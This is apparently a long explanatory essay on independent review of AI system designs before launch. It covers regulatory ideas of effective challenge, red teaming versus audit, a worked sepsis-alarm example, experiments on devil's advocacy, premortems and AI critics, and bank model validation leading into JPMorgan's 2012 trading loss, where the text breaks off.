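# Independent Challenge of AI System Designs Before Launch

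## What it means to challenge a design before launch

Independent design challenge is a review in which people who did not build an AI system criticise its design before launch, with the aim of improving it. The design includes the model, the data the system draws on, the staff who act on its output, and the arrangements for when it goes wrong. The *reviewer* is the person or group making the challenge, and may work inside or outside the developer's organisation.

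The main reason to challenge a design early is cost. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for outsiders to assess an AI project, and note that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix the sooner someone finds them. After launch, customers rely on the product, the firm has signed contracts and managers have staked their reputations on it. But before launch, reviewers have little evidence because nobody has used the system yet. They often have to predict problems, and a developer can reply that those problems may never occur.

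US bank regulators use the term *effective challenge* for critical review by people with expertise, independence and *standing*, which is the power to get a change made, a launch delayed or an objection answered. The idea is still current among regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among sixteen things to look at in a bank's use of AI.

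The term "effective challenge" has also passed into general AI guidance. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions they can take. *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on how organisations should run themselves, describes effective challenge as the "questioning of important design and implementation decisions" by people who know the subject and are senior enough to have those decisions changed.

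NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those instructions do not mention effective challenge, but they may well affect the Playbook's advice on diverse review teams. The rest of the Playbook's wording could change in the same revision.

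### Testing, red teaming and audit

Testers check whether a system meets its specification, while a reviewer who challenges the design asks whether the specification is good enough for the system's intended use. For example, if the specification for a courtroom transcription tool requires 95% of words to be correct, testers play it recordings and count the correct words. The reviewer asks whether 95% is accurate enough for a courtroom, where omitting the word "not" could reverse the meaning of testimony.

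*Red teaming* means attacking a system, or role-playing an opponent, to find its weaknesses. In AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for including the public in red teaming. It describes the main aim of red teaming as coverage, a view of the system's entire "harm surface", and concedes that the practice has no coherent theory yet.

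Auditors compare a system, or the organisation behind it, with a set of rules. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) defines a compliance audit as a check on whether an AI system adheres to laws, regulations and the organisation's own policies. Kim and colleagues add that audits concentrate on outcomes, come mostly after deployment and tend to be punitive. They prefer "assurance", a term from accounting, for reviews that also examine how people built the system, continue throughout its development and are meant to help. Assurance in this sense is the practice most similar to design challenge. The main difference is that assurance professionals grade a project against a matrix of best practices, while a design reviewer needs no such standard and may conclude that a project is a bad idea even if it follows every good practice.

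Outsiders without access to the system can still carry out a *methodology review*, in which they criticize how the developer tests the system but do not repeat the tests themselves. Some developers also write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer can then look for a *defeater*, a specific doubt that would invalidate a step in the argument, or write a *counter-case* arguing that the conclusion does not follow.

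In practice these activities overlap, and so do their names. The US cybersecurity agency CISA treats AI red teaming as a subset of testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* counts checks on resistance to attack, which others would call red teaming, as a form of audit. Several researchers whom Kim and colleagues cite use "audit" for reviews that begin long before deployment.

It is safer to classify a challenge exercise by the question it is meant to answer than by its name. Janssen (2026) does this in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, a proposal for how company boards should examine AI plans. Penetration testers ask whether an adversary can breach the technical perimeter. AI red teamers ask whether someone can induce the model to produce unsafe output. Governance red teamers ask whether the oversight arrangements hold up under pressure. A fourth exercise, which Janssen calls strategic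 assumption stress testing, examines which assumptions must be true for the plan to succeed and how good the evidence is for each. This is design challenge at the level of company strategy. One team could pursue all four questions at once, but answering one does not answer the others.

### Extending red teaming to the design stage

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes a way to close the gap from the red teamers' side. It argues that AI developers have adopted the name of an old practice but dropped most of its content. Red teaming goes back to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. After the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions, and the US Army later taught officers to argue against their own side's plans. These earlier efforts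 targeted plans, whereas AI companies mostly attack a finished model, long after the plan was settled.

Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams work at seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, what motives drive the project, and what new problems a solution might create in related areas. It also has the project's backers state what the system must never do, which often reveals assumptions they left unspoken when describing what they want. It might consider a scenario in which the system works technically but fails commercially or socially.

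At the design stage, the team examines the system's architecture and the people who will use and oversee it. The team asks what happens when the system meets a case outside its intended range, whether users will come to rely on it too much or learn to game it, and whether the planned human oversight is practical. It also checks that the engineers are building in monitoring and controls from the start, since adding them later is harder.

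This is nearly the same as design challenge, and it is a persuasive account of what reviewers should ask. However, Majumdar and colleagues argue for it without reporting any project that went better because of it. They acknowledge that lessons from cybersecurity may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically, that firms would have to reorganise to let so many departments work together, and that much of the tooling does not exist. They also accept that work before deployment will not anticipate every problem.

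The wider label can also mislead. If "red teaming" covers both trying to make a chatbot leak passwords and asking whether anyone needs the chatbot, a company can do only the first and truthfully announce that it has red-teamed the product. Using separate terms makes it harder for the company to imply that it has done both.

### Who can make the challenge

A second team inside the firm has the best access. Its members can read the code, sit in on meetings and ask engineers why a threshold is where it is. But they are also paid by the company that wants to launch. NIST suggests separate management for development and testing, and describes arrangements in which testers report through the risk function or directly to executives. This is meant to counter groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because so much has already been spent on it. NIST's *AI RMF Core*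 (2023), the part of the framework that lists desired outcomes, sets a lower bar. It says regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both.

Hired outsiders, such as consultants and specialist testing firms, can compare the design with others they have seen, and they have less loyalty to it. But Kim and colleagues note that a third party may lack access to critical information, while an insider may have a conflict of interest. Paid outsiders have a conflict too, since a consultant usually hopes for another contract. Janssen considers a review compromised if the reviewers report to the owner of the plan, if managers can narrow the scope or edit the findings before the board reads them, or if the reviewers stand to earn money from carrying out the plan. These conditions are sensible, but they come from a conceptual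 paper, and Janssen accepts that they reduce the risk of capture without removing it.

Public bodies such as regulators and government testing institutes can observe many firms, and some can compel a developer to hand over documents. They may know less about a particular system than its developer does. They also answer to governments, which can change their instructions, as the White House did with NIST.

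The people a system will affect know things that are not written down. A nurse knows which alarms colleagues have learned to ignore, and a benefit claimant knows how long an appeal really takes. But they may know little about the model, they have jobs or entitlements to protect, and those who come to meetings may not represent the rest. NIST advises organisations to involve affected people from the time a system is commissioned, and warns of "participation washing", or consultation for show.

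Academics, journalists, security researchers, campaigners and sometimes competitors criticize designs without being invited to. They are valuable because they have no obligations to the developer, but before launch they often have only a press release or a demonstration to work from. Many of them also get attention by finding fault, so they have reason to emphasize the most alarming interpretation of what little they can see.

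AI models are the newest reviewers. A model can read thousands of pages of design documents in minutes and argue against a plan as often as anyone asks. But it knows about a particular hospital or office mostly from those documents, so it can miss what they leave out. It may also share the blind spots of a system built on the same model or a closely related one. Using a model doesn't remove human judgement from the process either. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that whoever writes the instructions for a red-teaming exercise implicitly limits which harms it can reveal.

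These differences are a reason to combine reviewers. Majumdar and colleagues would assign model vulnerabilities to technical staff, conflicts with regulation to policy experts, and real-world effects to specialists in the relevant field. But even a well-mixed group can lack standing. A regulator may have standing by law, and an internal team may have it by company rule. Affected people and uninvited critics usually have only what they gain from publicity or from the support of someone with a vote on the launch.

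### What reviewers ask

Challenging a design mainly means asking what it takes for granted. Any plan rests on hundreds of assumptions, most of them harmless. A *load-bearing assumption* is one that, if false, would change the decision to launch. A reviewer finds it by supposing each assumption false and asking whether the launch would still make sense. Janssen suggests keeping a register that records what observation would disprove each assumption and grades the evidence as "documented", "tested", "inferred", "asserted", "contradicted" or "unknown". A board should not base a decision on an assumption that someone has merely asserted, and should treat missing evidence as a finding in itself. Janssen warns against confusing the grades, which describe the state of the evidence, with the odds of success.

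Reviewers then ask about the *operating environment*, meaning the people, data, institutions and conditions that will surround the system in use. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on understanding context, recommends checking that "design assumptions about the set of deployment contexts" remain accurate, and suggests that organisations document whether their training data still represents the setting as conditions change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that failures can also start outside the model, in other parts of the system or in how its parts fit together.

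Challenging a design includes asking what protects people when the system fails. A *fallback* is whatever limits the harm, such as a human check, a shut-off or an appeal. The framework's *AI RMF Core* calls for a demonstration that a system "can fail safely", particularly when someone uses it beyond the limits of its knowledge. A fallback also depends on assumptions of its own. For example, a human check works only if the person has the time, information and permission to disagree with the machine.

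Finally, reviewers ask whether there is a better plan. A *counter-proposal* is a reviewer's alternative, with or without AI. NIST tells organisations to look for "non-AI or non-technology alternatives that will lead to more trustworthy outcomes", and gives semi-autonomous and mostly manual methods as examples. It also allows for a "no-go" decision where the risks are too difficult to map. The counter-proposal needs the same scrutiny as the original. Otherwise it may look better only because nobody has looked for its defects.

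### An invented example: the sepsis alarm

A hypothetical hospital wants to buy an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The software screens 1,000 patients a day, of whom 20 have sepsis. It detects 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms among the other 980 patients, so 14% of its 114 daily alarms are true.

Testers would pass this product if its specification called for catching 80% of cases with false alarms for 10% of everyone else. A red team might discover that a loose sensor sets off the alarm. Auditors could confirm that the hospital had obtained the right approvals. A design reviewer would want to know what happens after the alarm rings. The plan credits the software with 16 patients, but that figure depends on nurses being able to answer every alarm, an assumption that rates as "asserted" at best on Janssen's scale.

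Suppose the nurses have time for 40 of the 114 alarms and choose at random because they can't tell which are true. They will reach 40 × 16/114, or about 6, of the 16 patients whom the software detected. Random choice is a simplification. Experienced nurses might do better, or they might do worse because they have learned that six in seven alarms are false and have stopped hurrying. Majumdar and colleagues warn of the same "alert fatigue" in monitoring AI systems, where frequent false positives can hide a real incident.

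The share of alarms that are true can fall in a new setting even if the software is unchanged. Suppose 20 in 1,000 patients had sepsis where the vendor tested the alarm, but only 10 in 1,000 do in this hospital. The alarm still detects 80% of patients with sepsis (8 of 10) and still goes off for 10% of those without it (99 of 990), so only 8 of 107 alarms, or 7.5%, are true. True alarms have halved, but false alarms have barely changed because nearly all patients in both settings don't have sepsis. If the nurses have time to answer 40 alarms, they will reach about 3 of the 10 patients with sepsis.

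A reviewer might respond by proposing a second check, in which software compares each alarm with laboratory results on file before alerting anyone. In the original setting of 20 cases, suppose this check lets through 14 of the 16 true alarms and only 20 of the 98 false ones. Nurses would then hear 34 alarms a day and could answer them all.

| Design, with 20 sepsis patients a day | Alarms | True alarms | Alarms answered | Sepsis patients reached | Sepsis patients missed |
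|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as planned | 114 | 16 | 114 | 16 | 4 |
| Original, with time for 40 answers | 114 | 16 | 40 | about 6 | about 14 |
| With the second check | 34 | 14 | 34 | 14 | 6 |

The counter-proposal detects fewer patients than the original design but reaches more than twice as many. This advantage depends on how many alarms the nurses have time to answer. If they could answer about 100 of the 114 alarms, the original design would match the counter-proposal at 14 patients reached, and if they could answer more, the original would do better. The two sides can therefore measure how many alarms this ward can answer in a day before launch.

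The second check also rests on assumptions. If it needed a fresh blood sample from each of the 114 patients, nurses would still have to do much of the work it was supposed to save, and if it took hours, it could delay treatment for the patients it confirmed. Nobody has said, for either design, how many of the 20 patients the staff already find without an alarm. Until someone counts them, the hospital cannot tell whether extra observation rounds, with no AI, would be a better use of the money.

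Each design also needs a fallback for the patients it misses. Under the original, with time to answer 40 alarms, about 10 of the 14 missed patients set off an alarm that nobody answered. The hospital could pass unanswered alarms to an emergency team, but that team would receive 74 a day, most of them false, and would soon be as overloaded as the nurses. Under the counter-proposal, the second check silenced the alarms of 2 of the 6 missed patients, and a repeat screening an hour later might catch them. The other 4 never trigger an alarm in either design. They depend on ordinary rounds, in which a nurse looks at every patient whether or not an alarm has sounded. A reviewer should find out whether the hospital plans to pay for the alarm by cutting those rounds.

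## Experiments on devil's advocates, counter-proposals and premortems

Management researchers and psychologists have spent decades testing ways to make groups criticise their plans. Few of these experiments involve AI systems, but unlike histories of real launches, they have a comparison group. Researchers can give two groups the same plan, provide only one with a critic, and compare the results.

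### How the procedures work

In *devil's advocacy*, someone has the job of attacking a plan. The name comes from an office that the Catholic Church created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In a typical management experiment, half of a group writes down a recommendation and the assumptions behind it. The other half looks for everything wrong with them and presents its objections, but doesn't have to suggest an alternative. The first half revises the recommendation, and the exchange repeats until both halves can accept it. At the hospital with the sepsis alarm, a devil's advocate would argue that nurses cannot answer 114 alarms a day.

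*Dialectical inquiry* requires the critics to write a counter-proposal. They reverse the important assumptions in the planners' written list and build the most credible plan they can from the result. Both sides then debate, agree on which assumptions to accept, and base a joint recommendation on them. If the hospital's plan assumes that nurses have time for every alarm, the critics assume that they have time for none, and might propose paying other staff for extra observation rounds. This is more work than criticism alone, and the management researcher Richard Cosier suggested that groups might get the same benefits without the counter-proposal.

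Both procedures work better if someone has found the assumptions first. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed a method for this, *strategic assumption surfacing and testing*. It begins by dividing people into groups whose views differ as much as possible. Each group lists everyone who can affect the plan or will be affected by it, and the assumptions about each of them that must hold for the plan to succeed. Members then rate each assumption for its importance to the plan and for how certain they are that it is true, and plot the ratings on a grid. The debate that follows focuses mostly on the important but uncertain assumptions.

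A highly important assumption in this method is roughly a load-bearing one. The certainty rating resembles Janssen's evidence grades, but it records the group's opinion, which can be wrong even when the group is certain. For example, hospital managers might rate "nurses will answer the alarms" as important and certain, and so never discuss it. A separate group of nurses would probably rate it differently, which is why the method starts with groups that disagree.

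In a *premortem*, a team assumes that its plan has failed and asks why, rather than asking whether it might fail. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007, and Collins sets out his steps in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Members separately write down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

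Klein describes a military project to build algorithms for air campaign planners. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it. The example shows how a premortem can help, though an ordinary meeting might have brought out the same problem.

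### Whether conflict produces better plans

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published a laboratory comparison of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus, where members talk until everyone can accept the answer. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

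Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with the average of what its members produced individually. The groups that used structured conflict did significantly better than their average member. The consensus groups did not, so on this measure they gained little from meeting. This is a modest standard, since a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one.

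Charles Schwenk later pooled the research in a meta-analysis (1990). According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not.

Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a computerised business game, and dialectical inquiry left their simulated companies in the best long-term position. The better method seems to depend on the task, so the case for having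 a critic is stronger than the case for making every critic write a rival plan.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that appointing someone to disagree gives a group the benefits of real disagreement. Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, four people sat at computers behind partitions and discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They chose among eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant appeared to receive from the others were scripted. In some groups, all the scripted members agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's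 advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in support of their original position. The devil's advocate therefore seems to have made them more confident in it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published the second experiment in 2001. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same scripted objections each time. The experimenters compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

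Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ, so the experimenter's request removed the benefit even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot hope to change that person's mind. The article gives the direction of these results but no effect sizes.

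Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar in 2002 with 201 employees and managers from various organisations. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or were split, had some of the groups use devil's advocacy, and observed what further information the groups looked for. A real split did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favourite option.

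The researchers measured different things, so these findings need not contradict Schwenk's. Nemeth counted the thoughts and ideas that individuals had after a discussion in which nobody had to answer the dissenter. In the management experiments, researchers judged finished plans, and the full procedure makes planners respond to each objection. An engineer may come away from a devil's advocate more convinced that the design is good and still fix a fault because the procedure requires an answer.

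The practical lesson for a design review is to look for people who already doubt the design before appointing one of its supporters as critic. Such people are easier to find outside the team. Readers may also treat a counter-case that a reviewer was commissioned to write as an exercise, and if Nemeth is right, the reviewer's assurance that the doubts are sincere would not entirely solve the problem.

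### Premortems and the 30% claim

Klein wrote in a 2007 article that people become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened. The figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, where, as Collins points out, it refers to the number of reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the paper provides no evidence about whether they were correct.

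A hospital team that would have listed ten ways for a sepsis alarm to fail might list thirteen after a premortem. The extra three could include alarm fatigue, or they could all be remote possibilities such as a flood in the server room. To measure whether people identify causes correctly, researchers need a plan that has already failed for known reasons.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came close to this in an experiment that Collins describes in detail. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a historical case in which the planners had missed serious risks.

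A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high-quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more of these risks, recommended more effective changes, and were better at finding risks that the original planners had missed. This evidence supports the premortem better than the 30% figure does, although it comes from a single scenario.

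Most other experiments measure confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

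Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested premortems on a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Each of 53 students imagined that the plan had failed, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most after the premortem, with an effect size of 0.81 standard deviations, large by the usual conventions. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did premortems in groups and those who did them alone, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

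A drop in confidence is useful only if people were too confident to begin with, and these two experiments do not show that the plans were bad. The later recovery in confidence could mean that the students had repaired the plan, or only that they felt they had.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments, four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did them were more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

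Engineers could do the same by attributing every imagined failure to careless users or bad data. A reviewer could guard against this by asking for at least one cause that the team could remove before launch. The task in the torpedo experiment, where premortem teams did recommend better changes, included this kind of request. Those teams were also examining someone else's plan, so they had no reason to protect their own reputations.

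### AI models as critics

An AI model is attractive as a critic because nobody has to risk a friendship by disagreeing. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate in groups that were predicting risks, and found that it could improve their decisions under some conditions.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on 138 groups of three strangers. Each group used text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" attributes, but each member knew only six of the ten attributes per candidate, and each member's information made a different candidate look best. Members could work out the answer only by sharing what they knew.

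In two thirds of the groups, a model followed the conversation without knowing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another option when the group agreed too easily. Depending on the version, it sent its messages to the whole group or privately to individuals. Of the 46 groups without the model, 15 (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With each version of the model, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did so, an odds ratio of 2.69 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

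This is a substantial improvement, but the experiment does not show that the devil's advocacy caused it, because the model also summarised and encouraged. Groups also had to be unanimous to count as correct, and the model raised the odds of a unanimous vote more than fourfold, so some of the gain may come from members agreeing more rather than reasoning better. There is some evidence that reasoning improved too. Groups in which everyone saw the model's messages shared an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model.

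Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested an AI critic on design work. They asked 45 interaction design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their work without help, 15 read prompts about conflicts between the people the site affects, and 15 received objections from an AI model. The model raised four objections in the voices of people such as city staff or older residents. The students in this group marked which objections were useful and which parts of the design they wanted to discuss, and the model then raised four more. All 45 students then revised their drafts.

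| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written prompts | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| "Reconsidered what makes a design effective" (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| "Changed my design thinking" (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |
| Own rating of having met the design goal (1–7) | 4.87 | 5.07 | 5.40 |

Students edited more with the AI critic (by 1.45 standard deviations) and with the written prompts (by 0.95) than with reflection alone, although Han and Martelaro warn that effects from such a small sample are probably inflated. Some edits sound sensible. One student had planned a chatbot to resolve every question online. After reading the model's objection that older residents might not use computers or smartphones, the student had the chatbot pass conversations to the city's call centre.

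Han and Martelaro describe the edits as improvements, but no independent judge compared the proposals, so it is unknown whether the designs improved. The students' ratings of their own success did not differ significantly between groups. The AI critic was also not significantly better than the written prompts at producing edits or reconsideration. A page of good questions may provide much of the benefit, although the prompts discouraged some students. Three of the 15 who read them did not add or revise any ideas.

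Students could also tell the model which parts of their design to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did. Some protected their decision to use a chatbot or AI, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks or that good design would address those risks. A design reviewer should examine such assumptions. If developers use AI critics before launch, someone other than the designer should decide which parts of the design the AI may critique.

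### What conflict costs

In the 1986 experiment, members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the decision than members of groups that used structured conflict. Acceptance matters because the people who lose an argument about a design often have to build the version that won. If they think the review was unfair, they may carry out its recommendations half-heartedly.

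De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. This is a good reason to doubt that more argument is always better, but it does not refute the experiments on devil's advocacy. The findings are correlations, and teams may argue because they are failing. The meta-analysis also includes unplanned conflict, while a devil's advocate argues within a procedure that has a purpose and an end. Disagreement does not always lower satisfaction either, since participants in *The Boundaries Extended* were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus.

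The drawbacks of dissent may also fall mainly on the dissenter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in South Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder option than the one the seniors favored, and told the seniors they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI raised only its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own.

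When the model generated only its own counterarguments, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose by an estimated 1.17 points on a seven-point scale. When it also relayed juniors' objections, their satisfaction fell by 0.63 points, and their average rating of how safe it felt to disagree was 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI. Juniors had hoped the model would get seniors to consider their views, but then saw the seniors dismiss them, one of whom said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

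Across the experiment, the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. This suggests that a critic can make a meeting more pleasant for dissenters without giving them influence over the decision. It does not mean that the decisions were wrong, because the tasks had no right answer and the seniors outnumbered the junior three to one.

### From the laboratory to a launch date

Many, but not all, of these experiments used students as participants, which is the usual objection to them. Gallop and Bischoff recruited engineers and programme managers, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recruited employees and managers. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, worked with fast-rising middle managers whose jobs included strategic planning.

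A more serious problem is that nobody in these experiments had a product to launch. The engineers in the torpedo experiment spent 45 minutes on someone else's plan and could recommend any change without delaying a contract or embarrassing a colleague. A team that has worked on an AI system for a year has strong reasons to defend it, and Nemeth's first experiment suggests that an appointed critic could make such a team even more defensive. But a committed team is probably also more overconfident than a group of strangers, so it may gain more from a premortem.

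The short tasks could also make criticism look less useful than it is. One design student who read the written prompts said it would take "a day or two" to understand the tensions they raised, but the session lasted about 90 minutes. Real reviewers may have weeks, and engineers know far more about their system than a student can learn from a case description. Engineers can also run a test to settle a disagreement, which most participants in these experiments could not.

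A company that launches dozens of AI features a year could test the effect of outside critics by randomly assigning some features to a critic and others to its ordinary review. Judges who do not know which review each feature received could rate the designs before and after the review. The company would also need to count both failures after launch and launches that it delayed or cancelled, since counting failures alone would miss the bad products that a critic stopped.

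## Bank models and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

Banks often adopt new models, and can lose money if the models are wrong. A model might estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or how much a set of trades could lose in a day. Since 2011, US regulators have expected banks to get an independent, critical review of important models, normally before relying on them. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, put a new risk model through such a review and approved it. The portfolio whose risk it measured lost about $6 billion that year.

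### What regulators asked for in 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* links the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. In the guidance itself, the regulators gave the more general reason that banks were applying models to more complex products and with more ambitious aims.

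The regulators defined a model as a method that turns data and assumptions into quantitative estimates. They said a model can cause harm mainly because it contains errors or because people misuse it, for example by applying a sound model to a new market without checking that its assumptions still hold.

The regulators' main remedy was effective challenge, which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". By this definition, a review that finds a serious fault but leaves the model unchanged is not effective. They said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

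Reviewers have good *incentives* if they gain nothing from approving the model. Banks can strengthen these incentives by separating reviewers from developers and basing reviewers' pay on the quality of their reviews. The regulators were wary of relying on a model's users, who are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". For example, a trader will complain if a model overstates the risk of a trade, but may say nothing if it understates the risk.

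*Competence* means both technical skill and knowledge of the business that will use the model. A statistician who has never worked with credit derivatives could check every equation and still miss an unrealistic assumption about how easily the bank could sell them. The regulators accepted that reviewers need to learn from the developer, but warned against treating the developer as an objective or sole source of information.

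*Influence*, which the first section called standing, comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. As evidence of it, the regulators suggested looking for past cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a review. This is a better test than reading job descriptions, although a bank with very good developers might have few such cases.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also said that if validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the bank could not fix them within the model's basic approach, it should reject the model. If a lack of data prevented full validation before launch, the bank should record that fact, tell senior managers and users, and add other controls.

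### How a validator examines a model

*Validation* means checking that a model performs as expected and suits its intended use. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued with SR 11-7, divides it into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Assessing *conceptual soundness* is the part of model validation most like design challenge. Suppose a bank has built a model of mortgage defaults using data from ten years of rising house prices. A validator reads the developer's reasons for choosing the method, the variables and the data, and asks whether those ten years resemble the conditions in which the bank will lend. If the model assumes that a borrower in trouble can always sell the house for more than the loan, the validator works out how many more defaults the model would predict if prices fell by 20%.

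The validator also compares the model with other theories and methods. A simpler model might predict defaults equally well, or another might give very different estimates for the riskiest loans. In *sensitivity analysis*, the validator changes the inputs slightly, first one at a time and then several together, to see whether the estimates change sharply. Testing extreme inputs helps show where the model stops being reliable.

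In *ongoing monitoring*, staff keep checking the data and code after launch, and record how often people overrule the model. If the results are consistently better when people overrule it, the model probably needs revision. Staff can also compare the model's estimates with those of another model, but the regulators warned against relying too much on a match. Two mortgage models would give similar, wrong estimates if each assumed that house prices never fall.

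*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what happened. One common form, *back-testing*, uses results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators' example was *value-at-risk* (VaR), the measure at the centre of the JPMorgan case. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure the size of those larger losses, which could be $101 million or $2 billion.

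To back-test a VaR model, validators count the days on which losses exceeded the estimate. In a year of 250 trading days, a good 95% model should have about 12 or 13 such days. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the model reports only half of the true VaR, the count rises to about 51. Over only ten days, however, this faulty model would have at most one such day 36% of the time, compared with 91% for the good model, so a short back-test can pass a model that halves the bank's apparent risk.

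### The review of JPMorgan's model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, who traded them in London, took such large positions that others in the market nicknamed him the London Whale.

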